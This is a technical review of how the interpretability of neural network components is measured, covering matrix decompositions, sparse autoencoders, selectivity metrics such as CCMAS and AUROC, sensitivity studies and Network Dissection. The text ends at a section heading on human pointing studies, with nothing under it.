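# Measuring the interpretability of learned features and matrix decompositions

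## Components and the claims made about them

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which passes on a list of numbers called its activations. The individual numbers often make little sense to a person, so researchers rewrite the activations as combinations of other units that they hope will make more sense, such as the directions along which the activations vary most or the entries of a large learned dictionary. This practice predates modern language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in 1991 Elman applied principal component analysis to the hidden states of a small recurrent network to follow how they moved as the network read a sentence word by word.

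A *component* is one direction, unit or factor that a decomposition produces, such as a neuron, a principal component or a dictionary entry. Components are easy to produce, but it is harder to determine how interpretable a whole set of them is, and whether one method yields better sets than another.

### One equation for many methods

Put the activations into a matrix *X*, with one row per input and one column per dimension. In a language model an input is usually a token, meaning a word or part of a word in its context; in a vision model it is an image or a patch of one. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, worked mainly on the residual stream, the running vector that every layer of a language model reads and adds to. In Pythia-70M, one of their models, that vector has 512 entries, so *X* has 512 columns.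 A decomposition approximates

*X* ≈ *ZD*

Each row of *D* is a direction, and each entry of *Z* is an activation score that measures how strongly one component responds to one input. The methods differ in the constraints they place on *Z* and *D*.

Neurons are the trivial case, where *D* is the identity matrix and *Z* equals *X*. They are worth studying mainly in the network's feed-forward blocks, where a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately and so distinguishes the coordinates from other directions (a "privileged basis"). The residual stream has no comparable operation that singles out its coordinates.

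Principal component analysis (PCA) finds mutually orthogonal directions of unit length. The first captures as much of the variance in *X* as one direction can, the second captures as much of the remaining variance as possible, and so on. The singular value decomposition (SVD) of the mean-centred matrix, *X* = *UΣV*ᵀ, gives the same result in one step, with *Z* = *UΣ* and *D* = *V*ᵀ.

Independent component analysis (ICA) seeks scores that are statistically independent. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) uses a version that centres the activations, whitens them (rescales them so that all directions have equal variance and no correlation), and then searches for the rotation whose scores look least like a bell curve. The intuition is that a component responding to only a few tokens has scores far from a bell curve, near zero on almost all tokens and very large on a few.

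Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative entries in *Z* or *D*, so components cannot cancel each other. Activations often have negative entries, so most work on networks uses semi-NMF, which keeps the scores non-negative but allows negative entries in the directions.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rebuilds each activation vector from a few components of a large dictionary. Cunningham and colleagues compute the scores of an activation vector *x* as *z* = ReLU(*Mx* + *b*), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and the rows of *M* are the directions. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the scores, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. Some later variants instead keep only the *k* largest scores. The decomposition's L0 is the average number of components with nonzero scores on one input.

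PCA and ICA are dense decompositions, in which most components have a non-zero score on most inputs, while an SAE is sparse. Neurons, PCA and ordinary ICA give at most as many components as *X* has columns, but an SAE may give many times more.

"The direction" of a component can be ambiguous. Liu and Han separate a reading map, which turns activations into scores, from a writing map, which turns scores back into activations. The two maps use the same vectors in PCA and in Cunningham and colleagues' SAE, which ties them, but the vectors generally differ in ICA. Researchers use the reading vector to study when a component fires and the writing vector to add the component to the network's state.

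The SVD can also decompose a single weight matrix instead of the activations *X*. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) flatten all of a network's weights into one vector and write it as a sum of components. They train the components to add up to the original weights, with each one simple (low-rank and spread over few layers) and only a few needed to reproduce the output on any one input. A weight component has no activation score in the ordinary sense. The nearest equivalent is its attribution, a gradient-based estimate of how much the output on a given input depends on that component. So far the method has recovered known mechanisms in three toy models.

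### Why reconstruction error cannot settle the matter

The obvious way to grade a decomposition is to ask how closely *ZD* matches *X*. This says almost nothing about the individual components. Take any invertible matrix *R* with as many rows and columns as there are components. Then

(*ZR*)(*R*⁻¹*D*) = *ZD*

The new scores *ZR* and the new directions *R*⁻¹*D* mix the old components in proportions set by *R*, but the rebuilt activations are identical. Any measure that depends only on the rebuilt activations therefore gives the same result for both sets of components. Such measures include the share of variance explained and the common test in which researchers feed the rebuilt activations back into the network and check how much of its performance is retained.

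Suppose one component fires with score 1 on French text and another with score 1 on computer code, and no input contains both. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees produces one component that scores 0.71 on French and 0.71 on code, and another that scores 0.71 on French and −0.71 on code. Reconstruction is as good as before, but neither new component has a simple description.

On each input, the rotation raised the sum of the absolute scores from 1 to 1.41 and the number of active components from one to two. It also introduced a negative score. An SAE's penalty or a ban on negative scores would therefore rule out the rotated version. The sum of the *squared* scores is still 1. *PathFinder* (2026), a method for decomposing several linked datasets together, penalizes the squared size of both factors. Rotations don't change those penalties, so the method then uses ICA to choose a rotation. Zhao (2026),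 in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the general reason why sparsity helps. When inputs tend to activate one component at a time, most rotations destroy that pattern, which doesn't exist if all components are always active.

Other constraints remove the freedom in other ways, and each leaves something open.

- PCA fixes its axes through right angles, uncorrelated scores and the ordering by variance, provided that the variances differ. *Claim-Specific Admissibility of PCA Biplot Interpretations* (2026) works through a case with four components whose variances stand at 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5. The data determine the first and last axes. For the middle two they determine only a plane, and any pair of perpendicular axes within it is as good as any other.
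- ICA starts from whitening, which cuts the freedom down to rotations and reflections, and then reduces that to the order and sign of the components, as *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) sets out. It needs scores that do not follow a bell curve. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) explains why: a rotated set of independent standard Gaussian variables is again a set of independent standard Gaussian variables, so the data cannot favour one rotation over another.
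- NMF has a unique solution, apart from order and scale, under conditions such as separability, which requires every component to appear nearly alone in at least one input.
- SAEs leave the order and scale of components open, and also what *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) describes as a linear combination ambiguity: one component may do the work of several others added together, so a single concept can end up in fragments. Barez and colleagues report that SAEs with the same design and data, but different random starting points, often share fewer than half of their components.

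A decomposition can have a unique solution without having interpretable components. PCA usually returns the same axes every time, but *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark for separating the attributes that a language model represents, notes that there is no easy way to tell what each principal component encodes. PCA chooses its axes by variance, and the directions of greatest variance may not match anything people have a word for. The constraints make it possible to ask what a component means, but answering that question takes a separate measurement.

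### Superposition, and components that mean several things

The standard criticism of neurons is that many are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated things. A component that responds to one thing is *monosemantic*. The leading explanation for polysemanticity is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

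Zhao illustrates the idea with five feature directions in a plane. If they are evenly spaced, neighbours have an inner product of 0.31 and other pairs have −0.81. When only the first feature is present, reading along its own direction gives 1 and reading along a neighbour's gives a spurious 0.31, which a modest threshold removes. When the first and third are present together, the reading for each is only 0.19, while the reading for the absent second feature, which lies between them, is 0.62. Overlap causes little error as long as features rarely occur together and large errors otherwise, which is why superposition needs sparse features. The neurons are the two axes of the plane. If the first feature lies along one axis, that neuron responds positively to three of the five features.

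If the superposition hypothesis is right, a method with no more components than dimensions cannot give every feature its own component. This is the main argument for giving SAEs dictionaries with more components than dimensions, but superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, that Lecomte and colleagues produced polysemantic neurons in networks with enough neurons for every feature to have its own, and that dictionary methods can find interpretable components where there is no superposition. Interpretable SAE components are therefore weak evidence about how the network stores its features.

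### Four things "interpretable" can mean

People who call a component interpretable may be claiming any of four things. Cunningham and colleagues examined a component, number 556 in their dictionary, that helps to distinguish these claims.

To call a component selective is to claim that it responds to one kind of thing. Component 556, for example, fires mostly on apostrophes, especially when its score is high. At low scores, it also fires on other punctuation. A component that fires on little besides apostrophes may still miss many of them, so the claim has two parts to check. Component 556 does miss some apostrophes, such as those in "they'll" and "don't", which other components cover.

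*It responds in a definite place.* In an image model, the claim might be that the component is active over the wheel of a car but not over the road. For a component made of weights, the place is a part of the network. A component can be selective without being localised. Braun and colleagues imagine a mechanism that only stores the fact that the sky is blue, but whose weights are scattered over neurons in several layers.

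*The component's scores are predictable.* Cunningham and colleagues had a language model write a description of each component from sample texts, then use the description to predict the component's scores on other texts. The correlation between predicted and actual scores is an automated interpretability score. It was 0.55 for a component described as "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'", and 0.57 for one described as responding to the number 5 and, more weakly, to personal names and some nouns. The second description lists unrelated things but predicts slightly better, so a component can be predictable without being monosemantic.

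*Changing it has one specific effect.* When Cunningham and colleagues removed component 556 from the residual stream, the score for "s" as the next token fell most, as one would expect after an apostrophe. About 12,000 token scores fell at least a little, and the paper's plot leaves out the small drops, so whether the effect counts as specific depends on the threshold. The claim also combines several smaller ones: that the behaviour disappears without the component, that the component alone can produce it, and that other behaviours stay the same.

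None of the four claims guarantees the others. Zhao warns in particular that a component with convincing top-scoring examples may play no part in the behaviour under study. Terminology can also hide the difference between what activates a component and what the component affects. Barez and colleagues, for example, define a polysemantic neuron as one that responds strongly to two concepts and also affects the behaviour tied to each, so looking only at what makes a neuron fire tests half of their definition.

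### One component, a set, or a contest between methods

Component 556 is evidence that at least one component of this SAE tracks apostrophes, but not evidence about the other components. Barez and colleagues list reporting carefully chosen examples, without failures or coverage figures, among the field's standing problems. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this in one table by showing the first five components in the dictionary's arbitrary order. These components score 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, with a mean of 0.31. Showing only the best two would have raised the mean to 0.56.

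To make a claim about a set of components, researchers need a rule for choosing which ones to score and a total to divide by. In an SAE dictionary, the total depends on whether they count *dead components*, which never or almost never fire. Barez and colleagues say that these make up 10 to 50 percent of a poorly tuned SAE, and mention a firing rate below 0.01 percent as a possible cut-off. If 30 percent of a dictionary is dead and researchers judge 70 percent of the live components interpretable, the share for the whole dictionary is 49 percent. Either figure is defensible if researchers make clear which one they are reporting.

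The claim that one method beats another is stronger still. It requires testing both sets of components on the same inputs, with the same scoring and comparable selection rules, and both methods must be working properly. Liu and Han argue that ICA had looked weak on language models partly because standard implementations often fail to converge on their activations. With a million activations from GPT-2 Small, a small and much-studied language model, a plain run succeeded on 2 of 12 layers. Normalising the activations first, and accepting a layer once 95 percent of its components had converged, raised that to 10. A comparison using the plain version would have reflected the software's failure to converge as much as the quality of the method.

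Principal component scores can be positive or negative, whereas the scores of an SAE or an NMF are never negative. Which end of a component counts as positive is an arbitrary choice, as *Directional Nonlinear Principal Components* (2026) emphasises, because PCA maximises the squared projection onto a direction, and the square is the same for the opposite direction. The two ends can mean different things. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) examined which tokens each end of ten principal components promotes in three language models. The positive ends tended to promote words of analysis such as "rationale", while the negative ends tended to promote words of agreement such as "indeed", mixed with rare fragments of program code. A single label for such a component would have to cover the words of analysis, the words of agreement and the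 code fragments.

The usual remedy is to split every signed component before scoring it. A score *z* becomes two non-negative scores, max(*z*, 0) and max(−*z*, 0), the second belonging to the reversed direction. This doubles the number of components without changing the reconstruction. *Unsupervised learning of Data-driven Facial Expression Coding System (DFECS) using keypoint tracking* (2024) did this to make a comparison with a non-negative method fair. It split eight principal components of facial movement into sixteen, and three volunteers judged ten of them (62.5 percent) interpretable by majority vote. For random directions and the raw coordinates of the residual stream, Cunningham and colleagues instead replaced negative scores with zero, which keeps only one end of each component. Which end is kept hardly matters for a random direction, but for a principal component with only one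 readable end, the verdict would depend on an arbitrary sign.

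## How selectivity is measured

Once every component has non-negative scores, we can measure its selectivity by comparing its scores on inputs of one kind with its scores on all other inputs. A component can fail to fire on inputs of that kind, or it can fire on other inputs. Measures differ widely in how much weight they give each error, and some count only one of them.

Suppose a test set has 50,000 images, 50 from each of 1,000 classes. A component scores 5 on 10 of the 50 bus images and on 250 of the 49,950 other images, with those 250 spread thinly across the other classes. It scores 0 on the rest.

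### Comparing average scores

Class-conditional mean activity selectivity (CCMAS) compares two averages:

CCMAS = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the mean score on the class with the highest mean, and μ_rest is the mean score over all inputs outside that class. The result ranges from 0, when the component responds equally to all classes, to 1, when it responds to only one class.

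For the bus component, μ_max is 10 × 5 / 50 = 1 and μ_rest is 250 × 5 / 49,950, or about 0.025. CCMAS is therefore 0.975 / 1.025, about 0.95. But the component does not fire on 40 of the 50 buses, and 250 of the 260 images on which it fires show something else.

The value is high because the component is zero on 99.5 percent of the other images, which brings μ_rest so close to zero that even a small mean for buses is large by comparison. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, constructed more extreme cases with ten classes of 100 images. A component that fires on a single image has a CCMAS of 1, the same as a component that fires on all 100 members of a class and on nothing else. CCMAS can also be misleadingly low. A component that scores high on every class, but slightly higher on one, has a CCMAS of only 0.06, even though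 all its top scores belong to that class.

This is a serious problem for comparisons of dense and sparse decompositions. Suppose a component's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 for buses and on 0 for other images. Setting negative scores to zero gives a hit rate of 84 percent and a CCMAS of 0.46. Subtracting 2 from every score before setting negative scores to zero makes the component sparser. The hit rate falls to 16 percent and the component carries less information about buses, but CCMAS rises to 0.82. If an SAE has a higher average CCMAS than PCA, the gap may be due almost entirely to the SAE having more zeros.

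The CCMAS formula doesn't work for signed scores. PCA centres the data, so each component's scores average zero on that data, and μ_rest must equal −μ_max × 50/49,950. The formula then gives 1.002 for every principal component, regardless of what it responds to. CCMAS only makes sense for principal components after each one is split into its positive and negative parts.

### Counting hits and false alarms

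The alternative is to set a threshold above which the component is considered to be firing, then count the firings. With the threshold at zero, the bus component gives the following results:

| Measure | Definition | Bus component |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (recall) | buses that fire it ÷ all buses | 10/50 = 20% |
| False-alarm rate | other images that fire it ÷ all other images | 250/49,950 = 0.5% |
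| Precision | buses that fire it ÷ all images that fire it | 10/260 = 3.8% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × hit rate ÷ (precision + hit rate) | 0.065 |
| Informedness | hit rate − false-alarm rate | 0.195 |
| AUROC | chance that a random bus outscores a random other image, with ties counting half | 0.60 |

A component that fires on every image has a perfect hit rate, because the hit rate doesn't count false alarms. Precision does, but it leaves out misses. F1 is high only when both hit rate and precision are high, but it changes with the threshold and with how common buses are in the test set.

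AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold, and a score of 0.5 is chance level. Like informedness, it doesn't depend on how common the class is. This helps when comparing classes of different sizes but is misleading when the class is rare. A component that fires on 90 percent of buses and 1 percent of other images has an informedness of 0.89 and an AUROC of about 0.95. In this test set, it fires on 45 buses and about 500 other images, so roughly 92 percent of its firings are false alarms.

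Many researchers compute precision only on the highest-scoring inputs. Gale and colleagues trace one version to Zhou and colleagues (2015), who took the 60 images that scored highest on a component, asked people to label them, and called the component an object detector if more than 75 percent had the same label. This calculation leaves out every image below the 60th. If the ten buses in the example scored 6 instead of 5, the component's top ten images would all be buses, but its hit rate would still be 20 percent.

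Localist selectivity is the strictest standard. A component meets it only if every input in the class scores higher than every input outside it. A graded version, recall at perfect precision, is the share of inputs in the class that score higher than every input outside it. This share is 20 percent when the ten buses score 6, and zero with the original scores.

### Measures that need no labels

For a language model there is often no list of classes to test against. Some statistics need only the scores.

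Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the scores after rescaling them to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and the bus component has one of about 190. Because ICA searches for scores far from a bell curve, kurtosis favours it by construction. Lifetime sparseness, which comes from neuroscience, is

*S* = (1 − (mean of *z*)² / (mean of *z*²)) / (1 − 1/*n*)

for scores *z* on *n* inputs. It is 0 when the component responds equally to all inputs and 1 when it responds to a single one. For the bus component it is 0.995.

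Lifetime sparseness and kurtosis measure how rarely a component fires and how unevenly its scores are distributed, not whether the inputs it fires on have anything in common. Both would be the same if the 260 firings fell on 260 images drawn at random. A component that fires on only one image out of 50,000, a corrupted one, has a lifetime sparseness of 1 and a kurtosis near 50,000.

Token entropy measures how widely a component's score is spread across tokens, which comes a little closer to capturing meaning. Let *p_t* be the share of a component's total score that falls on token *t*. The entropy, −Σ *p_t* log₂ *p_t*, is 0 bits for a component that fires only on "the" and 3 bits for one that divides its score equally among eight tokens. This works for components tied to particular words. A component for harmful requests, however selective, would have high entropy because it would fire on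 many different words. Components from untrained networks can also have low entropy.

### One network under several measures

Gale and colleagues applied most of the label-based measures to the same components, mainly in AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier. They ran the network on the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly and recorded 233 components from its last convolutional layer and about 5,000 neurons from the two fully connected layers after it, fc6 and fc7.

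Of the 2,239 neurons analysed in fc7, 1,487 had a CCMAS above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9 among their top 60 images. No component in any of the three layers was localist. The highest recall at perfect precision in any layer was 8 percent, for an fc7 neuron that responds to monarch butterflies and had a CCMAS of 0.90 and a precision of 0.97.

Another butterfly neuron, number 1199 in fc6, easily passes the 75 percent criterion, because 59 of its top 60 images are monarchs. But those 59 are only 5 percent of the 1,241 monarchs in the set, and 72 monarchs have a score of exactly zero. Lowering the threshold to the point where informedness is highest (0.82) catches most of the monarchs, but also many more images of other things. Gale and colleagues report that these other images make up more than 99 percent of those above the threshold. The image counts in the paper allow slightly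 less than 99 percent at most, which doesn't affect the argument. Gale and colleagues also call this figure a false-alarm rate, but it is one minus the precision. By the definition in their methods section, the false-alarm rate of a neuron with an informedness of 0.82 cannot exceed 18 percent.

Which components count as selective also depends on the measure. Across AlexNet, CCMAS had a correlation of 0.38 with precision and 0.14 with informedness. The hidden neuron with the highest CCMAS, 0.94, had 11 images of the relevant class among its top 100. One fc7 neuron had a CCMAS of 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among its top images was orangutans, at 14 percent. Such small gaps between classes were typical in fc7, where the mean CCMAS was 0.848 for the best class and 0.831 for the runner-up, so a high value did little to show which class a neuron was selective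 for.

People's judgements did not match the selectivity measures either. Gale and colleagues used an image generator to synthesise 100 pictures that strongly activated each component, then asked volunteers whether the pictures had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80 percent of the volunteers said yes for 59 percent of the output neurons, which are each trained to respond to one class. The same was true of 4 percent of components in the last convolutional layer and 3 percent in fc6. Even for these components, the name people gave never matched the class with the highest CCMAS in the convolutional layer, and matched it 19 percent of the time in fc6. For one component, everyone saw dogs and the top photograph was of a retriever, but the class with the highest CCMAS was "monitor".

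A test of two newer networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, used components that earlier work had labelled bus detectors because the places where they fired overlapped with labelled buses. The test set held 300 buses among 100,000 images. In VGG-16 trained to recognise scenes, the two components with the best overlap had 45 and 53 buses among their top 100 images. In GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the best component had 58, and several of the supposed detectors had none.

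Gale and colleagues conclude that such networks contain no object detectors in their hidden layers. They admit that what counts as a "detector" is partly a matter of terminology, and the figures can support a milder conclusion. Buses were 0.3 percent of the images, so a component with 58 buses in its top 100 finds them at nearly 200 times the chance rate. With any label-based measure, a neuron could also respond with perfect reliability to an orange and black wing pattern, or to a texture nobody has named, and still score badly as a detector of monarch butterflies. A low score is therefore evidence against the label tested, but some other description might still fit.

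Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, a short conference abstract, ran a similar comparison for faces, with a VGG-16 network trained on both face and object recognition. They used four criteria:

- an index that is satisfied when the response to faces is about twice the response to other things
- d′, the difference between the two mean responses in units of their spread
- a Wilcoxon rank test
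- a set of t-tests against each non-face category

The index classified up to 20 percent of single units as face-selective, and the other three measures at most 3 percent. For whole convolutional kernels (the same filter at all positions in the image), d′ gave the highest figure, up to 35 percent.

Lado and Dobs also ranked kernels by lesioning, that is, by how much removing them impaired face recognition. The index matched that ranking most closely, but the rank correlation was only −0.29 (the minus sign appears to come from numbering the most important kernel first). Yet when they chose 96 kernels by each criterion and trained a classifier to identify faces from them, accuracy was nearly the same for all four criteria. They take this to mean that the criteria capture similar task-relevant information. That may be right, but they report no control with 96 randomly chosen kernels, and facial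 identity may be readable from almost any 96. From the middle layers onward, the criteria agreed more in the trained network than in an untrained one. These results cover only one category and one architecture.

### Selective components and the network's performance

The weak match with lesioning is part of an older dispute over whether networks need selective components. Around 2018, several groups deleted selective neurons from trained networks and reached conflicting conclusions. Deletion is an imprecise test because removing one neuron changes little if others do the same job, and because removing a neuron after training cannot show whether the network had to learn it.

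Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, therefore changed the training. Their selectivity index is CCMAS with a tiny constant added to the denominator, which prevents division by zero for dead components. They averaged it over the units of each layer and then over the layers, leaving out the output layer, and put the average into the training objective:

loss = classification error − α × mean selectivity

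A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. They trained 20 networks from different random seeds at each setting.

In ResNet20, a small image classifier trained on the ten classes of the CIFAR10 dataset, Leavitt and Morcos cut mean class selectivity 2.5-fold with no loss of accuracy. A roughly 20-fold cut, almost to zero, lowered accuracy by about 2 percent. In ResNet18, trained on the larger Tiny ImageNet dataset, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2 percent. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried, and at the strongest setting ResNet20's accuracy fell to about 30 percent. Dead units probably don't explain most of this loss. Rewarding selectivity produced many of them, but accuracy hardly recovered when Leavitt and Morcos used an activation function that keeps units from dying.

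Leavitt and Morcos tested whether the networks had met the penalty by rotation, moving class selectivity from single units to directions that combine several of them. They compared penalised with ordinary networks using canonical correlation analysis, which is unaffected by rotation, and found that the two differed more than penalised networks differed among themselves. They also searched for linear combinations of units with high selectivity, and found that the penalty had suppressed selectivity there too. They searched only alternative bases, which have no more directions than the layer has units, so their results don't settle what a much larger dictionary would have found.

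The experiment shows fairly well that an image classifier can do without class-selective units with little or no loss in performance. It supports less about components in general than the title suggests. As the paper notes, a unit that carries some information about many classes has a low selectivity index, so lowering the index does not necessarily remove information. A unit may also be selective for edges or fur while responding to every class. And a network trained without the penalty may still rely on its selective units. The result does imply that a high selectivity score is not evidence that a component is important.

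### Why top examples cannot reveal misses

Most descriptions of SAE components start from the texts on which the component scores highest. These include only texts on which the component fired, so they leave out any on which it should have fired but didn't. A component that fires on all harmful requests and one that fires on only one in twenty could therefore have equally convincing top examples.

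The relation between the quantities is simple:

hit rate = precision × (how often the component fires) / (how often the kind occurs)

For the bus component, recall is 0.038 × 0.0052 / 0.001, which matches the earlier figure of 20 percent. Precision can be estimated from a gallery, although only at high scores, and the firing rate is easy to count. Measuring how often the kind occurs requires searching for harmful requests, or buses, without using the component.

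In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) avoid the search by having a language model write the missing texts. They define a component's sensitivity as the probability that it fires on texts similar to those that already fire it. For each component, they collect 15 examples from 2 million tokens of text, ten with the highest scores and five sampled in proportion to the score, and cut each to the firing token plus ten tokens on each side. GPT-4.1-mini then writes ten similar texts, and the sensitivity is the share of these on which the component fires. The prompt doesn't include a description of the component. In early trials, adding one made the new texts less likely to fire it, apparently because the descriptions were too general.

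The main test used an SAE with about a million components on the middle of Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model. Most components scored well on sensitivity, but sensitivity correlated only weakly (0.24) with an automated interpretability score. Of the 1,347 components with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6 percent) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less and 23 (2 percent) had 0.2 or less, though Tian and colleagues describe these as "many interpretable features".

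A low figure might mean that the language model wrote bad texts, so Tian and colleagues had people compare texts with a component's real examples without knowing where each text came from. The raters judged 79 percent of the generated texts that failed to fire the component "indistinguishable" from its examples, compared with 83 percent of the texts that did fire it. Only one of the 62 failures seemed unrelated. This largely rules out bad generation, but a component might still follow a narrower rule than the one used to write or judge the texts. In that case, the component is consistent and doesn't fire because the texts fit only the broader rule.

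Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries got wider, from 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 components to between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million. It also fell with width in seven smaller-scale SAE designs, including one designed to cope with growing width. Absorption may partly explain the decline. In absorption, a broad component for mathematics, for example, stops firing on algebra because a narrower algebra component fires instead. At a fixed width, SAEs with a higher L0 had somewhat higher sensitivity.

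These averages cover only part of each dictionary. Tian and colleagues dropped components that had fewer than 15 examples or that stopped firing on more than a tenth of their own examples when these were shortened. These filters removed 51 percent of components at the smallest of these widths and 79 percent at the largest. The remaining components are probably simpler and more common, and the sensitivity of the rest is unknown. The measure also does not penalize stray firings. A component that fires on every token has a sensitivity of 1, so sensitivity needs to be reported alongside precision.

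### Sensitivity under a fixed budget of active components

In a TopK SAE, which keeps only the *k* highest scores on each input, a component can stop firing even if its own score stays the same, because another component's score has risen above it. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*. They took texts on which a component fired, had GPT-4o reword them, checked the rewordings by hand, and counted how often the component still fired. Their main results are for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and for components that fire on 0.5 to 5 percent of inputs, which they call rare.

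Earlier SAEs had usually increased in width and *k* together. To separate the two effects, Huang and colleagues trained three SAEs for each combination of three widths and three values of *k*. Averaged over widths, the sensitivity of rare components was 0.645 at *k* = 32, 0.591 at 64 and 0.497 at 128. Averaged over values of *k*, it stayed between 0.570 and 0.589 as width increased from 3,072 to 12,288. Reconstruction error fell as *k* increased, so choosing *k* by reconstruction alone would have led to the setting with the lowest sensitivity.

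This happens because many scores fall close to the cutoff. The gap between the lowest score kept and the highest score dropped was below 0.01 on about 10 percent of inputs at *k* = 32 and on 54 percent at *k* = 128. With gaps that small, a slight change of wording reorders the scores. In one example, a paraphrase of a sentence about the band BIGBANG moved a component from rank 128 to rank 155. Among active components, those nearest the cutoff became inactive on 94.1 percent of paraphrases, and those farthest from it on 0.6 percent.

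This seems to contradict Tian and colleagues, who found higher sensitivity with more active components and lower sensitivity in wider dictionaries. SAE design cannot fully explain the disagreement, because Tian and colleagues included TopK SAEs in their smaller comparison. They averaged over all components that passed their filters and looked for firing on individual tokens. Huang and colleagues looked at a band of rarer components and averaged each text's activations into a single vector before applying the SAE, although they had trained it on single tokens. They also compared much smaller widths. Their band excluded components that fired on fewer than 0.5 percent of inputs, which made up nearly three quarters of the live components in the widest SAE. Until someone runs both procedures on the same SAEs, the effect of *k* on sensitivity in ordinary token-by-token use is unsettled.

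Huang and colleagues also tried to improve sensitivity by adding a training penalty that applies when a component active on the original text does not stay clearly ahead of its closest competing components on the paraphrase. On texts not used to design the penalty, the sensitivity of rare components rose from 0.467 to 0.555, with almost no change in reconstruction error. The gain was much smaller in Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 0.929 to 0.946, and there was none in Gemma-2-9B. The same SAEs that scored 0.467 without the penalty had scored 0.585 on the texts used for development. Changing the test texts moved sensitivity by 12 points, more than the penalty did on the new texts, so sensitivities from different text collections are not directly comparable.

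## How localisation is measured

Most selectivity measures treat an image as a single item on which a component either fires or doesn't, so they ignore position. Localisation can refer to the *response*, meaning where in an image or text a component fires, or to the *weights*, meaning how few input coordinates it uses. A filter for the colour blue may have only a few weights and still fire across the whole sky, so a result about one is weak evidence about the other. Researchers also use "localising" to mean searching for the part of a network that carries a causal variable, but that search relies on interventions.

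### Overlap with labelled regions

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, introduced a widely known measure of where an image component fires. They compare its firing with the labels in Broden, a dataset they assembled from five existing ones, which covers colours, materials, textures, parts, objects and scenes. Most labels outline exact pixels, while those for textures and scenes apply to the whole image. The components are the channels of a convolutional layer, each of which produces a coarse grid of scores for every image. The procedure has four steps:

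1. Record the component's scores at every position in every image.
2. Set a threshold that only 0.5 percent of these scores exceed.
3. Enlarge each grid of scores to the size of its image by interpolation, and mark the pixels at or above the threshold.
4. For each concept, count the pixels that are both marked and labelled, and divide by the number that are marked, labelled or both.

Bau and colleagues calculate the intersection over union (IoU) by adding up the intersection and the union over the whole dataset before dividing, so one well-matched image can't produce a high value. They call a component a detector for a concept if the IoU is above 0.04, and if several concepts qualify, they keep the one with the highest IoU. For a whole layer, they report the number of different concepts that have a detector, which they call unique detectors.

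Suppose a component marks 1,000 pixels, an object covers 4,000, and 800 pixels belong to both. The union is 4,200 pixels and the IoU is 0.19, nearly five times the cut-off, but the component misses 80 percent of the object. An overlap of only 193 pixels would pass, though it is less than 5 percent of the object and 19 percent of the marked area. IoU is equal to F1 / (2 − F1), where F1 is computed over pixels instead of images, but the cut-off allows many misses or false alarms.

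The cut-off has to be low because the threshold fixes the marked area at about 0.5 percent of all pixels. If a concept covers 10 percent of the pixels, its IoU can't exceed 0.05 even if every marked pixel lies on it. A concept that covers more than 12.5 percent, or less than 0.02 percent, can't pass. These limits are approximate because Bau and colleagues count only images with at least one label in the concept's category. An IoU of 0.05 could thus mean near-perfect precision for sky but mostly false alarms for a lamp. This helps explain how several supposed bus detectors in Gale and colleagues' test could have no bus among their top 100 images. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the order of the networks, which supports comparisons between networks more than it supports the label on any one component.

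The 0.5 percent rule helps dense decompositions by giving every component the same firing rate, which removes the advantage that extra zeros give sparse components under CCMAS. The rule fails for an SAE component that fires at fewer than 0.5 percent of positions. The threshold is then zero, and since no score is below zero, step 3 marks every pixel. Marking only positive scores would solve this, but the firing rates would differ again.

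Bau and colleagues checked the labels against human judgement, using an AlexNet trained to recognise places. Raters saw 15 images per component with the most active regions highlighted, and judged whether a phrase described most of those regions. In the last convolutional layer, they endorsed an existing human-written label for 194 of 256 components. Among these 194, a second group of raters accepted the human-written label 91 percent of the time, and raters accepted the automatic label 71 percent of the time. In the first layer, the figures were 82 and 37 percent. Bau and colleagues attribute the 37 percent to Broden's limited set of colours and textures. As with the label-based measures of selectivity, a low score is evidence only against the labels tested. Two different labels can also both be reasonable. People labelled one component "windows", while its best match in Broden was the texture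 "chequered".

Unlike reconstruction error, IoU depends on the choice of components. When Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 components of the last convolutional layer, the number of unique detectors fell by 80 percent. Smaller rotations produced smaller falls. This is good evidence, at least for this layer, that single neurons are easier to interpret than random combinations of them, contrary to what earlier work had suggested. Random directions in this layer still yield a fifth as many unique detectors, so a count of detectors means little unless it is compared with the count after rotation.

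The number of components also affects the count. When Bau and colleagues widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 components and changed the layers after it, they found many more unique detectors. Widening it to 1,024 or 2,048 added few concepts. Their ranking of architectures, with ResNet first and AlexNet last, uses raw counts, so it may partly reflect layer width.

### Asking people to point

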